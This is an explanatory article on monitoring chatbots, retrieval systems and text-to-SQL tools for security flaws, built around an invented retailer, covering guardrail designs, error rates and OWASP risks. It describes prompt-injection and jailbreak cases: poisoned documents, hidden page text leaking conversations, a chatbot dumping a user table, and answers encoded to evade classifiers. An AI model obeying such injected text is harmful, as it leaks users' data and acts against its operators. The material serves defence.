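# Monitoring LLM applications in production for security vulnerabilities: chatbots, retrieval-augmented generation and text-to-SQL

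## How chatbots, retrieval systems and text-to-SQL work, and where each can be attacked

A large language model (LLM) is a program that generates text from the text it receives. Organisations usually build an application around the model for customers or staff to use, and three kinds are common. A chatbot answers messages in conversation. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the application searches a store of documents when a question arrives and adds what it finds to the model's input. In text-to-SQL, the model translates an ordinary question into SQL, the language of relational databases, and the application runs the resulting query. The security of these applications depends heavily on what developers connect to the model. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, point out that the same text can be harmless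 in an isolated chatbot and dangerous where the model can write to a database.

An invented retailer, with illustrative figures, shows how the three systems differ. Its assistant handles 100,000 requests a day. About 70,000 go to a chatbot on the public website, which anyone can ask about delivery times and opening hours. Another 25,000 go to a document search that covers the returns policy, product manuals and data sheets uploaded by suppliers. The remaining 5,000 are employees' questions to the sales database, which has tables of orders, customers and stock. Only staff can question the database, but outsiders' text still reaches the database tool through the names, reviews and delivery notes stored in the tables.

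### A chatbot request

A developer writes a system prompt, the standing instructions that the application places before the user's message. The retailer's system prompt might set a tone, summarise the delivery terms and forbid the chatbot from promising refunds. When a customer types a message, the application joins the system prompt, the earlier turns of the conversation and the new message into one sequence. The model extends that sequence one token (a word or part of a word) at a time until the answer is complete. The application displays the answer in the customer's browser or passes it to other software.

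The developer controls the system prompt, but the customer controls the message and, over several turns, a growing share of the model's input. Anyone with a browser can therefore attempt prompt injection, which uses text to make the model follow an attacker's instructions. Injection is direct when the user types it. A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a model produce what its safety rules forbid, such as instructions for a weapon, and Hashemi Natanzi and Tang treat it as a possible goal or subclass of injection. A stranger can also inject an instruction that gets the retailer's chatbot to promise a refund. This breaks no safety rule, so a check that looks only for forbidden content is unlikely to flag the answer.

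An attacker can get forbidden text, free computing time and perhaps the system prompt from a chatbot that is not connected to other systems. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang rate a system prompt leak as minor if the prompt holds only general guidance and serious if it holds passwords or private data. They advise developers to treat the prompt as configuration that outsiders may recover.

An attack can do more damage with each system a chatbot is connected to. *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, published by the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), describes a scenario in which an attacker's message causes a customer-support chatbot to query private data stores and send emails. Displaying the chatbot's answer can also create a vulnerability. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) describes a demonstration against the chat interface of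 DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, in which the model's answer contained code that could read the user's session data once the browser ran it. The web page was at fault because it displayed the answer without first preventing any code in it from running.

### A retrieval request

Before anyone asks a question, a RAG application collects documents, cleans them, splits them into passages and converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings. When a customer asks whether she can return an opened kettle, the application converts her question into an embedding too and finds the passages whose embeddings are closest to it. It puts those passages in the prompt with the system prompt and the question, and the model uses all three to generate its answer.

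Nouyep, Salva and Puys (2026), in *A Security Meta-Model for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, divide this path into 11 modules and find 8 attack surfaces along it. They emphasize two trust boundaries, where documents enter the store and where retrieved passages enter the prompt. A document written by an attacker can remain in the store, and its text can directly influence the output once it is retrieved into the prompt. The cleaning and indexing stages have no attack surface of their own, but a malicious document that is let into the system can still reach them.

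So the author of each retrieved passage controls part of the prompt, as the customer does through her question. At the retailer, that author may be the legal department or a supplier. This makes indirect prompt injection possible, in which the instruction arrives inside a document, web page, email or database record. A supplier's data sheet could contain a sentence telling the model to recommend that supplier's kettle or discourage returns. The supplier never has to contact a customer, and one document can affect everyone whose question retrieves it. Planting malicious or false content in the store is known as poisoning. Injection can also leak private data. In another OWASP scenario, hidden text on a web page causes the model summarising it to insert an image link that sends the user's private conversation to an outside address.

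An attacker may also get confidential data simply by asking for it. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang note that a RAG application can leak even when its base model is safe, because the search may return documents that the user has no right to see. If somebody has put supplier contracts into the retailer's index, a polite question about wholesale prices could retrieve one without looking like an attack. Nouyep and colleagues cite work in which similarly benign-looking queries extracted stored knowledge.

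Their catalogue, drawn from 43 publications, contains 38 attacks, of which 12 enter through the documents. Because 31 of the publications are mainly about attacks, the count is a guide to where attacks are possible but a poor guide to how often a retailer would meet them. They also cite an experiment in which retrieval increased unsafe outputs in 8 of 11 models, even when the documents were safe. A team that tested its model without retrieval should therefore test it again with retrieval.

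### A text-to-SQL request

Here the application gives the model the user's question and the database schema, a description of the tables and their columns. Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Reimagining Text-to-SQL*, state the task formally. For a question q and a schema S, the system outputs the query

Q̂ = arg max Pr(Q | q, S),

that is, the query Q with the highest probability given the question and the schema. Their example is a table of orders and the question of how many orders customers placed in 2023. The model has to turn "how many" into a count and "in 2023" into a condition on the year column, which gives `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM Orders WHERE year = 2023;`. The database runs the query and returns the result rows. In many applications the model then receives those rows and puts the answer into a sentence.

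The formula has no term for the user's identity. A query that lists every customer's address may correctly translate the question, whether the person asking is the head of sales or a temporary worker with a stolen password. Something else has to limit access, such as the permissions of the database account that runs the query.

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe an earlier study by Pedro and colleagues of a chatbot without those limits. The chatbot's database account could read every table and run any type of statement. An outside web user could obtain the whole table of users by asking for it in plain language, without knowing SQL. Prompt instructions against statements that change or delete data were not dependable, since injection could bypass them. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian conclude that the model usually carries the attacker's influence to a component that trusts its output, rather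 than creating the underlying vulnerability itself.

An attacker can also reach the model indirectly, through the rows a query returns. In the same study, an attacker added a record to the database that had no effect until another user asked about job postings. The record could then cause the model to answer that there were none. The retailer's equivalent would be a delivery note that a customer types at checkout and that enters a prompt weeks later, when an analyst asks about late parcels.

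Wrong answers also occur without an attacker. The model has to turn "last year" into an exact range of dates, and a word like "name" may match columns in several tables. On BIRD, a benchmark of 12,751 question-and-query pairs over 95 databases, the best published test result that Dave and colleagues report is 81.67% of questions answered correctly. If the retailer's tool did equally well, about 900 of its 5,000 daily answers would be wrong. The real error rate could be higher or lower, because the retailer's tables and questions differ from BIRD's. A faulty query often runs without an error and returns a plausible number, so the employee may have no reason to doubt it.

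### Why prompt injection persists

Web developers have long dealt with a similar-looking problem called SQL injection, in which text that a user types into a form becomes part of a database command. The dependable fix is to send the command and the text to the database separately, so that the database never interprets the text as a command.

A language model has no such separate channel. It receives the system prompt, the customer's message and the supplier's data sheet as tokens in one sequence, and calculates which token is likely to follow. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes an official of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) as saying "there is only ever 'next token'".

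Developers mark which part of the sequence is the system prompt, and model makers train their models to give it priority. This training makes a model more likely to obey the developer, but other text can still override the system prompt. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian built a test application whose model could send web requests, ran five attack scenarios against seven models, and found that susceptibility varied substantially between models. A more resistant model reduces the number of successful attacks, but those that succeed can still use the unsafe connection.

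The NCSC official said only that it was "very possible" that prompt injection might never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be. That judgement is based on how present models work, and a different design might one day separate instructions from data. For applications running now, the NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* advises treating injection as a residual risk that no product removes. It describes the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program that an outsider can trick into using its authority on their behalf. It suggests judging the impact by the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools, which is not much for the retailer's chatbot but includes reading or changing anything the database account is allowed to for the database tool. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, the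 official adds that an LLM may be the wrong choice for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

### The main risks and the OWASP list

The best-known catalogue of these dangers is OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications. OWASP (2026) replaced the 2025 list with a new edition in August 2026. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the risks in this order: prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure, excessive agency (a model with more power to act than its task requires), supply chain risks, data or model poisoning, unbounded consumption, misinformation, hidden context exposure, weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, and improper output handling. Hidden context exposure is a broader version of the 2025 edition's system prompt leakage.

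Four kinds of harm are common to all three of the retailer's applications. Prompt injection has no row in the table because it is a way of causing these harms.

| Risk | Chatbot | Document search (RAG) | Text-to-SQL | Nearest OWASP 2026 entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The answer reveals the system prompt or another customer's details | The search returns documents the user may not see | The query returns rows or columns beyond the user's rights | Sensitive information disclosure (2), hidden context exposure (8) |
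| Unauthorised action | Little without tools; with them, unapproved emails or refunds | A planted passage triggers any tools the assistant has | The query changes or deletes records | Excessive agency (3) |
| False answers | The chatbot invents a policy or a promise | The answer repeats a false or outdated passage | The query runs but answers a different question | Misinformation (7) |
| Excessive cost | Floods of messages, or very long ones | Questions that pull many long passages into the prompt | Queries that scan or combine very large tables | Unbounded consumption (6) |

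Practitioners' votes carried 75% of the weight in the ranking, and data on 6,639 incidents from public databases carried the other 25%, according to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that prompt injection would not have made the top ten on the incident data alone. OWASP's explanation is that teams fight injection hard, so few clean successes reach a public database. That may well be right, but reports would also be scarce if victims failed to notice injections or kept quiet about them, and the published counts cannot separate these possibilities. Voters put misinformation near the bottom, but the incident data raised it two places.

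The list covers models used as components inside an application. Help Net Security quotes the project leads as saying that once a model has tools to call and memory that lasts between sessions, its risks belong to a separate OWASP list for agents, which are systems that take actions on their own. The first list covers the retailer's chatbot today, but giving it a tool for issuing refunds would bring it closer to being an agent.

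### Vulnerabilities, attacks and incidents; guardrails and monitoring

Security teams need to count vulnerabilities, attacks and incidents separately. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang define a vulnerability as a weakness in design, implementation, integration or operation that someone can exploit or trigger by accident, and an attack as an intentional action by an adversary. An incident is an event in which harm or a breach occurs. Suppose the retailer's analysts need only sales totals, but the database account can also read customers' addresses. That access is a vulnerability even when nobody is exploiting it. An employee who tries to extract the addresses is making an attack, whether or not it works. If the system returns the addresses, the retailer has an incident, even if the question was innocent, so a fall in attacks doesn't prove that incidents are falling.

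A guardrail is a check that runs during a request and can block or change the input, an intermediate step such as the SQL, or the output. It has to run while the user waits, often with little information beyond that one request. Monitoring means recording and analysing live behaviour to find attacks, failures and changes, whether or not anything blocks them. If forty accounts each ask the document search a harmless-sounding question about one supplier's prices, a guardrail that checks each question separately will probably allow them all, but an analyst with the day's log may see that someone is assembling a price list. However, an analyst who finds a leak in the log hours later cannot get the leaked data back.

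Monitoring also helps the retailer find out how often its guardrails block honest customers. If nearly all of the 100,000 daily requests are legitimate and a guardrail wrongly blocks 1% of those, it blocks about 1,000 legitimate requests a day, and few of the affected customers will complain.

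## Checking what goes into and comes out of a chatbot

A guardrail on the retailer's public chatbot can check each message before it reaches the model and each answer before it reaches the customer. *SoK* (2025), a survey of guardrails against jailbreaks, also covers checks that run inside the model while it generates. Those checks need access to the model's internal calculations, which a retailer usually doesn't have if it rents the model from another company.

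Every check makes two kinds of error. Its false-block rate is the share of legitimate requests it blocks, and its miss rate is the share of attacks or forbidden requests it lets through. Each check also adds to the time the customer has to wait.

### From fixed rules to LLM judges

The check that needs the least computing power is a fixed rule, which searches for text that fits a known pattern, such as a payment card number or a phrase common in injections. Rules run as ordinary code, without a model, and give the same result every time. Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, tested rules on 200 attacks placed in computer security logs, along with 1,000 harmless log lines. They had disguised 50 of the attacks, for instance by encoding the text or replacing letters with lookalikes. A filter that reversed the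 disguises caught all 50 and blocked no harmless lines. However, the researchers wrote the filter to undo the same four disguises they had applied, so the result is weak evidence of how it would handle others. Rules also miss a customer who uses ordinary sentences to talk the chatbot into promising a refund, because those sentences contain no known pattern.

Pattern matching alone is often not enough to detect sensitive personal data, because whether a name is sensitive can depend on the sentence it appears in. *OneShield* (DeLuca, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an IBM system that combines patterns with small classifiers and scores each item by its context. The system covers 13 types of personal data.

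A similarity check takes a little more computation. It converts a message into an embedding, as the document search does, and compares it with stored examples of permitted or forbidden text. It can detect a known attack that has been reworded, but is likely to miss one unlike any stored example. OneShield uses similarity to look for confidential documents in a model's output. It finds the closest candidates by embedding and then compares the wording, which is slower but can show that a passage is a copy.

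A detector is a classifier that scores text for signs of attack. In *LlamaFirewall*, Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025) present two versions of Meta's PromptGuard 2, with 22 million and 86 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They set each version's threshold so that it flagged 1% of harmless prompts. The smaller version then caught 88.7% of English attacks and took 19.3 milliseconds per check on a data-centre graphics processor, while the larger caught 97.5% and took 92.4 milliseconds. The test data came from different datasets than the training data, which makes the result more credible, but Meta has not published the test.

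Meta trained PromptGuard 2 to recognise only explicit jailbreak techniques, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions. Chennabasappa and colleagues describe these techniques as repetitive and full of patterns, which makes them easier to detect than attempts to change the model's goal. A polite request for another customer's address may use none of them. Wrongly blocking even 1% of legitimate chatbot messages would stop about 700 a day.

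Sensitive words can cause far more false blocks when a classifier has not been tuned for the task. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) reports that one such classifier wrongly flagged 85 of 238 legitimate questions about law and compliance (35.7%). At the retailer, a customer's question about how to post a kitchen knife safely might also be wrongly flagged.

The most flexible and usually slowest option is an LLM judge, a language model that checks whether an input or output breaks a stated policy. The policy can be written in ordinary prose, so a judge can apply a rule such as "do not promise refunds" without being trained on examples. Koutidis and colleagues put LLM judges before and after their main model, using the open-source toolkit NeMo Guardrails. The main model on its own caught 25.0% of attacks when it classified the text. With the judges, the share caught rose to 94.5%, and they blocked one of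 the 1,000 harmless lines. The median time per request rose from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds.

Much of that delay came from the hardware, a single Apple computer running a 14-billion-parameter model. Faster hardware would shorten the delay, but each permitted request would still need three model calls in a row to check the input, generate the answer and check the output. The low false-block rate may not carry over to a chatbot, because customers' messages look more like attacks than machine logs do.

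Only two years ago, teams had to accept worse trade-offs. *Building a Domain-specific Guardrail Model in Production* (Niknazar, Haley and colleagues, 2024) describes a seven-billion-parameter guardrail for schools that aimed for a median time of one second. It caught 80.8% of inappropriate messages and wrongly flagged 7.6% of appropriate ones. Shortening its instructions and output to save time lowered those rates to 74.2% and 6.4%.

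### Combining cheap and expensive checks

Independent checks can run at the same time. A practitioner's blog post, tianpan.co's *Your Guardrail Is a Model Too* (2026), explains that the customer then waits only for the slowest check, whereas the delays add up when checks run one after another. OneShield runs its checks in parallel. This doesn't reduce the total computation, since every message still goes through the most computationally demanding check.

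A cascade saves compute by running a light check on every message and a heavier check only on the messages the first one flags. If the first check flags a share r₁ of attacks and the second confirms a share r₂ of those, the cascade catches r₁ × r₂ of all attacks, so it cannot catch more than the first check flags. If the checks use c₁ and c₂ units of compute per message and the first flags a share e of all messages, the cascade uses an average of c₁ + e × c₂ units per message.

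Koutidis and colleagues put a weak first check, a three-billion-parameter model, in front of their judges and forwarded only the messages it classified as hostile. The median time fell to 0.18 seconds, but the share of attacks caught also fell, to 58.0%. When they also sent the judges the messages classified as harmless, the share caught rose back to 95.0%, but this took more model calls than using the judges alone.

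Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, avoided this at Anthropic by making the first check overcautious. Their classifiers screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first classifier used about a third as much computing time as the second, and they set its threshold to flag nearly all known attacks, which sent about 10% of traffic to the second classifier. By the formula, the average computing time is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of what it takes to run the second classifier on everything. A false alarm from the first classifier uses some computing time but doesn't block anybody.

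Anthropic later replaced the first classifier with a probe, a simple calculation on numbers the protected model already produces while generating a response. The probe adds almost no computation, and it passed about 5.5% of traffic on to the next stage. The final system used 3.5% of the computing power of its previous design. The retailer could copy the cascade, but it probably couldn't use the probe unless it runs its own model.

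Operators can also use a detector's confidence to choose which messages to send to a second check. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) tests ResponseGuard, a detector for text and images. With the least confident half of cases referred, its error rate fell from 17.2% to 5.5% on the cases it kept. The overall benefit depends on the second check being better than the detector, and half of all traffic is a lot to refer.

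### Why the answer needs its own check

An input check cannot prevent a bad answer to a harmless question. A customer may ask about a late parcel and receive an invented compensation policy or someone else's phone number. Attacks that pass the input check may also become obvious in the model's answer.

The output check should cover the question as well as the answer. Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could tell the model to answer in code words or riddles, which looked innocent to a classifier that checked only the answer. Attackers also scattered a forbidden question through harmless text for the model to reassemble. The team therefore replaced its input classifier with one that checks the user's message first, then rechecks it together with the answer as the model writes it.

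Attackers invited by Anthropic found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts on the older design and 2 in 226,000 on the new one. The new design's rate is less than half the older one's, but the difference could be luck, because 226,000 attempts at the older rate would have produced only about four weaknesses. The final system, which includes the probe, had one weakness in about 198,000 attempts, and nobody found a method that worked on all eight test questions. Both later systems had lower rates than the older design, so a real improvement is likely, though its size is uncertain.

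### Uber's list of permitted intents

Most of these checks look for signs of harm. Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Guardrail*, describe a system at the ride-hailing company Uber that checks whether a message belongs to the assistant's job. They divide the set of all possible messages, Q, into two parts that do not overlap:

Q = Q_allow ∪ Q_block.

A ride-booking assistant should reject a request for medical advice, even from a well-meaning user, because it was not built to give it. Nobody can list every sentence that a chatbot should accept or reject, so the team writes short descriptions of what users want, called intents. An allowlist describes the permitted intents and a blocklist the forbidden ones.

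A language model drafts the allowlist by reading the assistant's code, system prompt and tools and inferring which requests the assistant supports. The guardrail then runs in shadow mode, processing live traffic and recording its decisions without enforcing them. These records reveal legitimate requests that the draft left out. The retailer's first list might cover deliveries, returns and opening hours, and a week in shadow mode would probably show that customers also ask about gift wrapping.

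The team compared four designs:

- Similarity search was fastest, but engineers had to maintain examples for every assistant, and it coped poorly with new kinds of request.
- A model trained on each assistant's examples did well on those assistants but worse on new ones, and needed retraining when their duties changed.
- A hybrid used similarity for clear cases and an LLM judge for the rest. It was accurate, but the team would have had to run and maintain both systems.
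- An LLM judge that reads the intent lists matched the hybrid's rating for accuracy and was the easiest to maintain. Uber chose this design for both input and output.

Uber wanted 90% of checks to finish within 100 milliseconds. Models hosted by OpenAI and Anthropic could not meet this target consistently, so the team tested five models that it could run itself. It chose Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has about 30 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion for each token. This model approved 99–100% of legitimate messages, with a median time of 95 milliseconds. The smallest candidate took 81 milliseconds but approved only 49–67% of legitimate messages.

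The chosen model also approved 15% of generic adversarial prompts, the highest share of the five models. A related model, Qwen3-VL-30B, approved only 7% of those prompts and 96–99% of legitimate messages, but took 150 milliseconds. Uber gave up some protection to get a faster check and fewer false blocks. That may be reasonable for an assistant that cannot do much damage, but it would be harder to justify for one that can move money.

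### What the PAGE benchmark measured

The team also built a benchmark called PAGE (Persona-Aware Guardrail Evaluation), with 2,180 labelled messages for four assistants that handle office documents, Slack messages, banking and travel. The messages include users' requests and assistants' answers, so PAGE tests both input and output checks. They come from existing benchmarks, a language model and templates. Another 288 are legitimate requests to one assistant that the team reassigned to another, such as a hotel booking sent to the banking assistant. These are hard to reject because nothing about them looks suspicious.

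The main results use 2,000 messages and leave out 180 that mix permitted and forbidden requests. About half of the 2,000 are legitimate, a quarter are attacks and a quarter are out of scope. All values are percentages.

| What the judge received | Accuracy | Miss rate | False-block rate | Attacks caught | Out-of-scope messages caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General description of the assistant | 85.7 | 25.0 | 3.7 | 92.6 | 57.3 |
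| Allowlist | 93.2 | 9.9 | 3.7 | 96.8 | 83.3 |
| Allowlist, revised once | 95.9 | 4.7 | 3.6 | 97.0 | 93.5 |
| Blocklist only | 71.2 | 49.0 | 8.7 | 87.2 | 14.5 |
| Allowlist and blocklist | 94.9 | 2.0 | 8.2 | 99.2 | 96.8 |

Most of the improvement comes from out-of-scope messages. The judge caught 92.6% of attacks with only a general description, and the revised allowlist raised this by 4.4 percentage points. The blocklist did badly because it describes attacks, which don't include out-of-scope messages such as a hotel booking sent to a bank. Its 71.2% accuracy therefore depends heavily on how many of these messages the benchmark contains. That figure understates how well the blocklist would work for a retailer that doesn't mind its chatbot answering the occasional trivia question, although the blocklist also caught fewer attacks than the general description did.

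Pal and colleagues conclude that a blocklist does not usefully add to an allowlist. Whether that holds depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Adding the blocklist cut misses from 47 to 20 but raised false blocks from 36 to 82. This would make the retailer's public chatbot worse, because nearly all of its traffic is legitimate, but a bank might accept those numbers. Uber itself keeps a central blocklist of common attacks for all its assistants.

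The benchmark favours the allowlist in one respect. The team based the labels on the same written allowlists that it gave to the guardrail, so PAGE measures how faithfully the judge applies a list, not whether the list covers what real customers want. The team also revised the allowlist after studying its errors on PAGE, which could have inflated the score. To check this, the team tested the first version on one half of PAGE and the revised version on the other half, which had not informed the revision. Accuracy still rose from 92.4% to 96.0%. This is good evidence that the revision helped, although about 17% of the messages written for the four assistants are repeats, and similar ones may have landed in both halves.

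The false-block rate also differed between assistants. It was 0.8% for travel and 6.4% for banking, so the retailer would need to test the guardrail on its own chatbot rather than rely on the average. It would also have to decide how to handle mixed messages. The guardrail blocked 92.2% of them, so a customer who asks about a parcel and requests a birthday poem in the same message would probably get no answer to either.

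### Staying under 100 milliseconds

Uber's judge is much faster than the one Koutidis and colleagues tested, partly because it outputs a single token, allow or block, and a written explanation would take longer. About 93% of the judge's input is instructions and policy that stay the same from one request to the next, so the server processes that part once, keeps the result in memory and reuses it. The system also rejects any input longer than 4,096 tokens before the model starts work.

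On one accelerator, a processor specialised for AI, the 90th-percentile time for a check stayed between 57 and 61 milliseconds as the load rose from 5 to 50 checks a second. The slowest 1% of checks took more than 100 milliseconds once the load reached 30 a second. These times exclude the network and the rest of the application, and each exchange needs two checks.

The retailer's 70,000 exchanges a day would require 140,000 checks, or an average of 1.6 a second. One accelerator could therefore handle peaks of ten times the average, but the retailer would have to pay for it around the clock and keep a spare.

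The length limit can block legitimate requests. It rejected 2.1% of Uber's production inputs. If most of those came from honest users with long messages, the limit alone wrongly blocked a larger share of requests than the guardrail's stated false-block rate of under 1%. Pal and colleagues do not explain whether that rate includes legitimate requests rejected for length.

### Releasing a change safely

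A small change to an intent list can block thousands of customers, so Uber treats each change as a software release. An engineer edits a copy of the current policy, and the team tests the edited copy on three pools of examples. One holds clear cases that the guardrail must never get wrong, another holds attacks and difficult borderline cases, and the third comes from live traffic. The team excludes the examples that prompted the change, and near-copies of them, because the new policy could otherwise pass by fitting cases its author had already seen.

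A candidate policy must meet preset limits for security, false blocks, reliability and speed on all three pools. An independent person reviews it before it goes live. It then runs in shadow mode on a sample of live traffic, and engineers study the cases where its decisions differ from those of the active policy. Next, the team enforces it on a limited part of the traffic before extending it to the rest. If something goes wrong, the team stops the release and keeps or restores the previous policy. This is quick because the policy is a configuration file, separate from the software that runs the model.

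Disagreements in shadow mode show engineers where to look, but not which policy is right. To determine that, Uber uses adjudication, an independent review that gives a sampled request its true label. A stronger model first labels the request without seeing the guardrail's decision. Reviewers then examine the cases where the stronger model and the guardrail disagree, and a sample of those where they agree. Without that sample, the team would miss errors that both models make.

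### How good are the production numbers?

Pal and colleagues report a false-block rate below 1% and a miss rate below 2% in production, "across various agents". They don't state how many messages they labelled, how many of those were attacks or what period the rates cover. A team would need to check about 150 independently labelled attacks and find no misses to be 95% confident that its miss rate is below 2%.

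The production rates are also better than those in the team's own tests. The guardrail missed 4.7% of forbidden messages on PAGE, and the same model approved 15% of generic adversarial prompts in the selection test. These results don't necessarily conflict, because real attacks may be cruder than the test prompts, and Uber may have improved its policies since choosing the model. The production rate may also count misses as a share of all traffic, which would make it low simply because attacks are rare. Without the sample size and the exact calculation, 15% is the safer number to plan with for deliberate attacks.

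The evaluation also leaves out several threats. It assumes a malicious user who can only send messages, so it does not cover indirect injection through documents or tools. The guardrail does not inspect actions the assistant takes before its final answer, and the results do not show that it stops attacks that build up over several turns. In a separate test, automated attackers had several attempts and, in the worst case, were given the exact allowlist. The guardrail still blocked over 85% of attacks from the strongest attacker, but the attacking models often refused to write attacks, so a determined person might do better.

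Other systems report different combinations of speed and error:

| System | Source | Target of the test | Time or computing cost | Attacks missed | Legitimate traffic blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard 2, 86 million parameters | Chennabasappa and colleagues | Explicit jailbreaks in English | 92.4 ms per check | 2.5% | 1% (set in advance) |
| Persona Guardrail, revised allowlist | Pal and colleagues | Attacks and out-of-scope messages | 57–61 ms at the 90th percentile | 4.7% | 3.6% |
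| NeMo Guardrails | Koutidis and colleagues | Attacks in security logs | 14.14 s median per request | 5.5% | 0.1% |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ | Cunningham and colleagues | Help with weapons of mass destruction | 3.5% of the previous design's computing cost | One serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts | At most 0.05% of all traffic |

The table is not a ranking of the systems, because each test used different attacks. Anthropic's 0.05% is the share of requests that its system would have refused, rightly or wrongly, during a month in shadow mode, so the share wrongly refused cannot be higher. The rate is low partly because few people ask about such weapons, so the retailer could not expect the same rate from a guardrail that also checks for refund promises.

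A detector can also perform very differently on live traffic than on a balanced test. On IBM's test data, 96% of the flags raised by OneShield's self-harm detector were correct. On real contributions to an open-source project, it missed no self-harm content, but only 30–38% of its flags were correct because such content was rare.

### Blocking or redacting

A guardrail can mask part of a message instead of rejecting all of it. OneShield's detectors only report what they find, and a separate policy manager allows the text, masks part of it or blocks it. The policy manager receives all the findings together, so it can permit a person's name or mildly rude language on its own but block a sentence that combines a name with hate speech. The guardrails described in Databricks' *Configure guardrails for Unity AI Gateway endpoints* can also block or sanitise content.

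Redaction works well when it is clear where the unwanted text starts and ends. If a customer pastes a card number into a question about a late parcel, the retailer can mask the digits and still answer. Blocking is safer for an injected instruction, because its meaning may be spread over several sentences and any part left behind could still influence the model. Masking part of an answer can also change its meaning and mislead the customer, who should therefore see that something has been removed.

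### Checking an answer as it appears

Most chatbots display an answer while the model is still generating it. If the guardrail checks the answer only once it is complete, the customer may already have read the harmful part. Holding the answer back until it has been checked avoids this, but the customer then sees nothing until the model has finished. Checking each sentence before displaying it is a compromise.

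*SentGuard* (2026) gives formulas for the delay. An answer of N tokens, generated at v tokens a second, takes N/v seconds. If the answer has M sentences or fragments, each check takes D seconds and the model pauses for every check, the total is

N/v + M × D.

If the model keeps generating while the guardrail checks the previous fragment, the total is

N/v + (M − 1) × Δ + D, where Δ = max(0, D − (N/M)/v).

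Δ is the time a check still needs when the next fragment is ready. The average answer in the study had 160 tokens in 16 fragments, and each check took 36 milliseconds, so pausing for every check adds 576 milliseconds. If the chatbot keeps generating during the checks, at an illustrative 50 tokens a second, a ten-token fragment takes 200 milliseconds. Each check then finishes before the next fragment is ready, so Δ is zero and the customer waits only 36 milliseconds longer in total. The study simulated these delays from stored answers, and a busy live service could be slower.

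ResponseGuard, tested sentence by sentence, stopped 95.0% of harmful answers before they finished and withheld 87.7% of the harmful text. However, the researchers chose a threshold that favours early stopping over a low false-block rate. A threshold that blocks less readily would cut off fewer harmless answers but let more harmful text through.

A check run early in an answer has little text to work with, so one odd word can trigger it. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) tests a guardrail on each new token and counts an answer as unsafe only after two unsafe predictions in a row. Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's scores over neighbouring tokens for the same reason.

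Forbidden content can also be split between fragments. If a rule forbids showing a customer's name together with a card number, the name may arrive in one fragment and the number in the next. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (2026) deals with such two-part rules. The filter has to keep a record of what has already passed and stop the fragment that would complete the violation before it reaches the customer.

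### When the guardrail itself is down

A guardrail can time out, crash or return an answer the application cannot read. The application must then either continue without the check (fail open) or refuse the request (fail closed). *PolicyGuard* (2026), which checks developers' prompts to coding assistants for confidential data, fails closed in all these cases. The stated reason is that a leak cannot be undone, whereas a wrongly blocked prompt only inconveniences the developer.

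Products differ in what they do by default when a check fails to complete. LangWatch's gateway, which sits between an application and its model, refuses the request, as does the guardrail described in LiteLLM's *Vigil Guard*. TrueFoundry's *Guardrails overview* describes a default of letting the request through so that the application stays available, and the library in Mend's *Error handling* also continues unless the developer selects a strict mode. Defaults can change between versions, so the retailer should switch off the guardrail in a test environment and see what happens.

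Overload is a likely cause of guardrail failure. According to tianpan.co, teams often give the guardrail much less capacity than the main model, so it is the first part to become overloaded when traffic rises. If it fails open, an attacker may be able to disable it by flooding the chatbot with messages. If it fails closed, the same flood takes the chatbot offline. Load tests should therefore include the guardrail.

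The retailer can decide separately for each check what happens when it stops working. It could let the chatbot keep answering without the topic check, because an off-topic answer does little harm, but withhold answers when the check for personal data is down. LangWatch's documentation suggests failing open, which means letting traffic through when a check fails, for uses such as best-effort redaction on low-stakes traffic. Fixed rules can keep running on the retailer's own server even when a remote judge is unavailable.

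The application should also log guardrail failures separately from blocks. The gateway in MuleSoft's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails Policy* returns one error code when content violates the policy and another when the check cannot run and failing open is disabled. If the retailer logged both as blocks, an outage would look like a wave of attacks. The application should also mark requests that pass without a check, so that staff can examine them once the guardrail works again.

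## Protecting a retrieval system's documents and answers

Checks on what customers type cannot catch a false claim or an instruction in a supplier's data sheet, so protecting the retailer's document search has to start with the documents.

### Who may add documents

Harang (2024), in *Practical LLM Security*, draws on NVIDIA's tests of dozens of LLM applications and treats anyone who can get text into a prompt as a possible attacker. In one case, the attacker silently shared a malicious Google document with the victim, and the document corrupted the assistant's answers. His main advice is to search only vetted, authoritative sources where possible, or at least only documents that the user or their organisation owns.

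The retailer cannot vet every supplier, but it can limit which answers a supplier's text can affect. It could link each data sheet to the supplier's own product numbers and search the sheet only when a question is about those products. A dishonest supplier could still lie about its kettle, but its data sheet would not affect answers about the returns policy.

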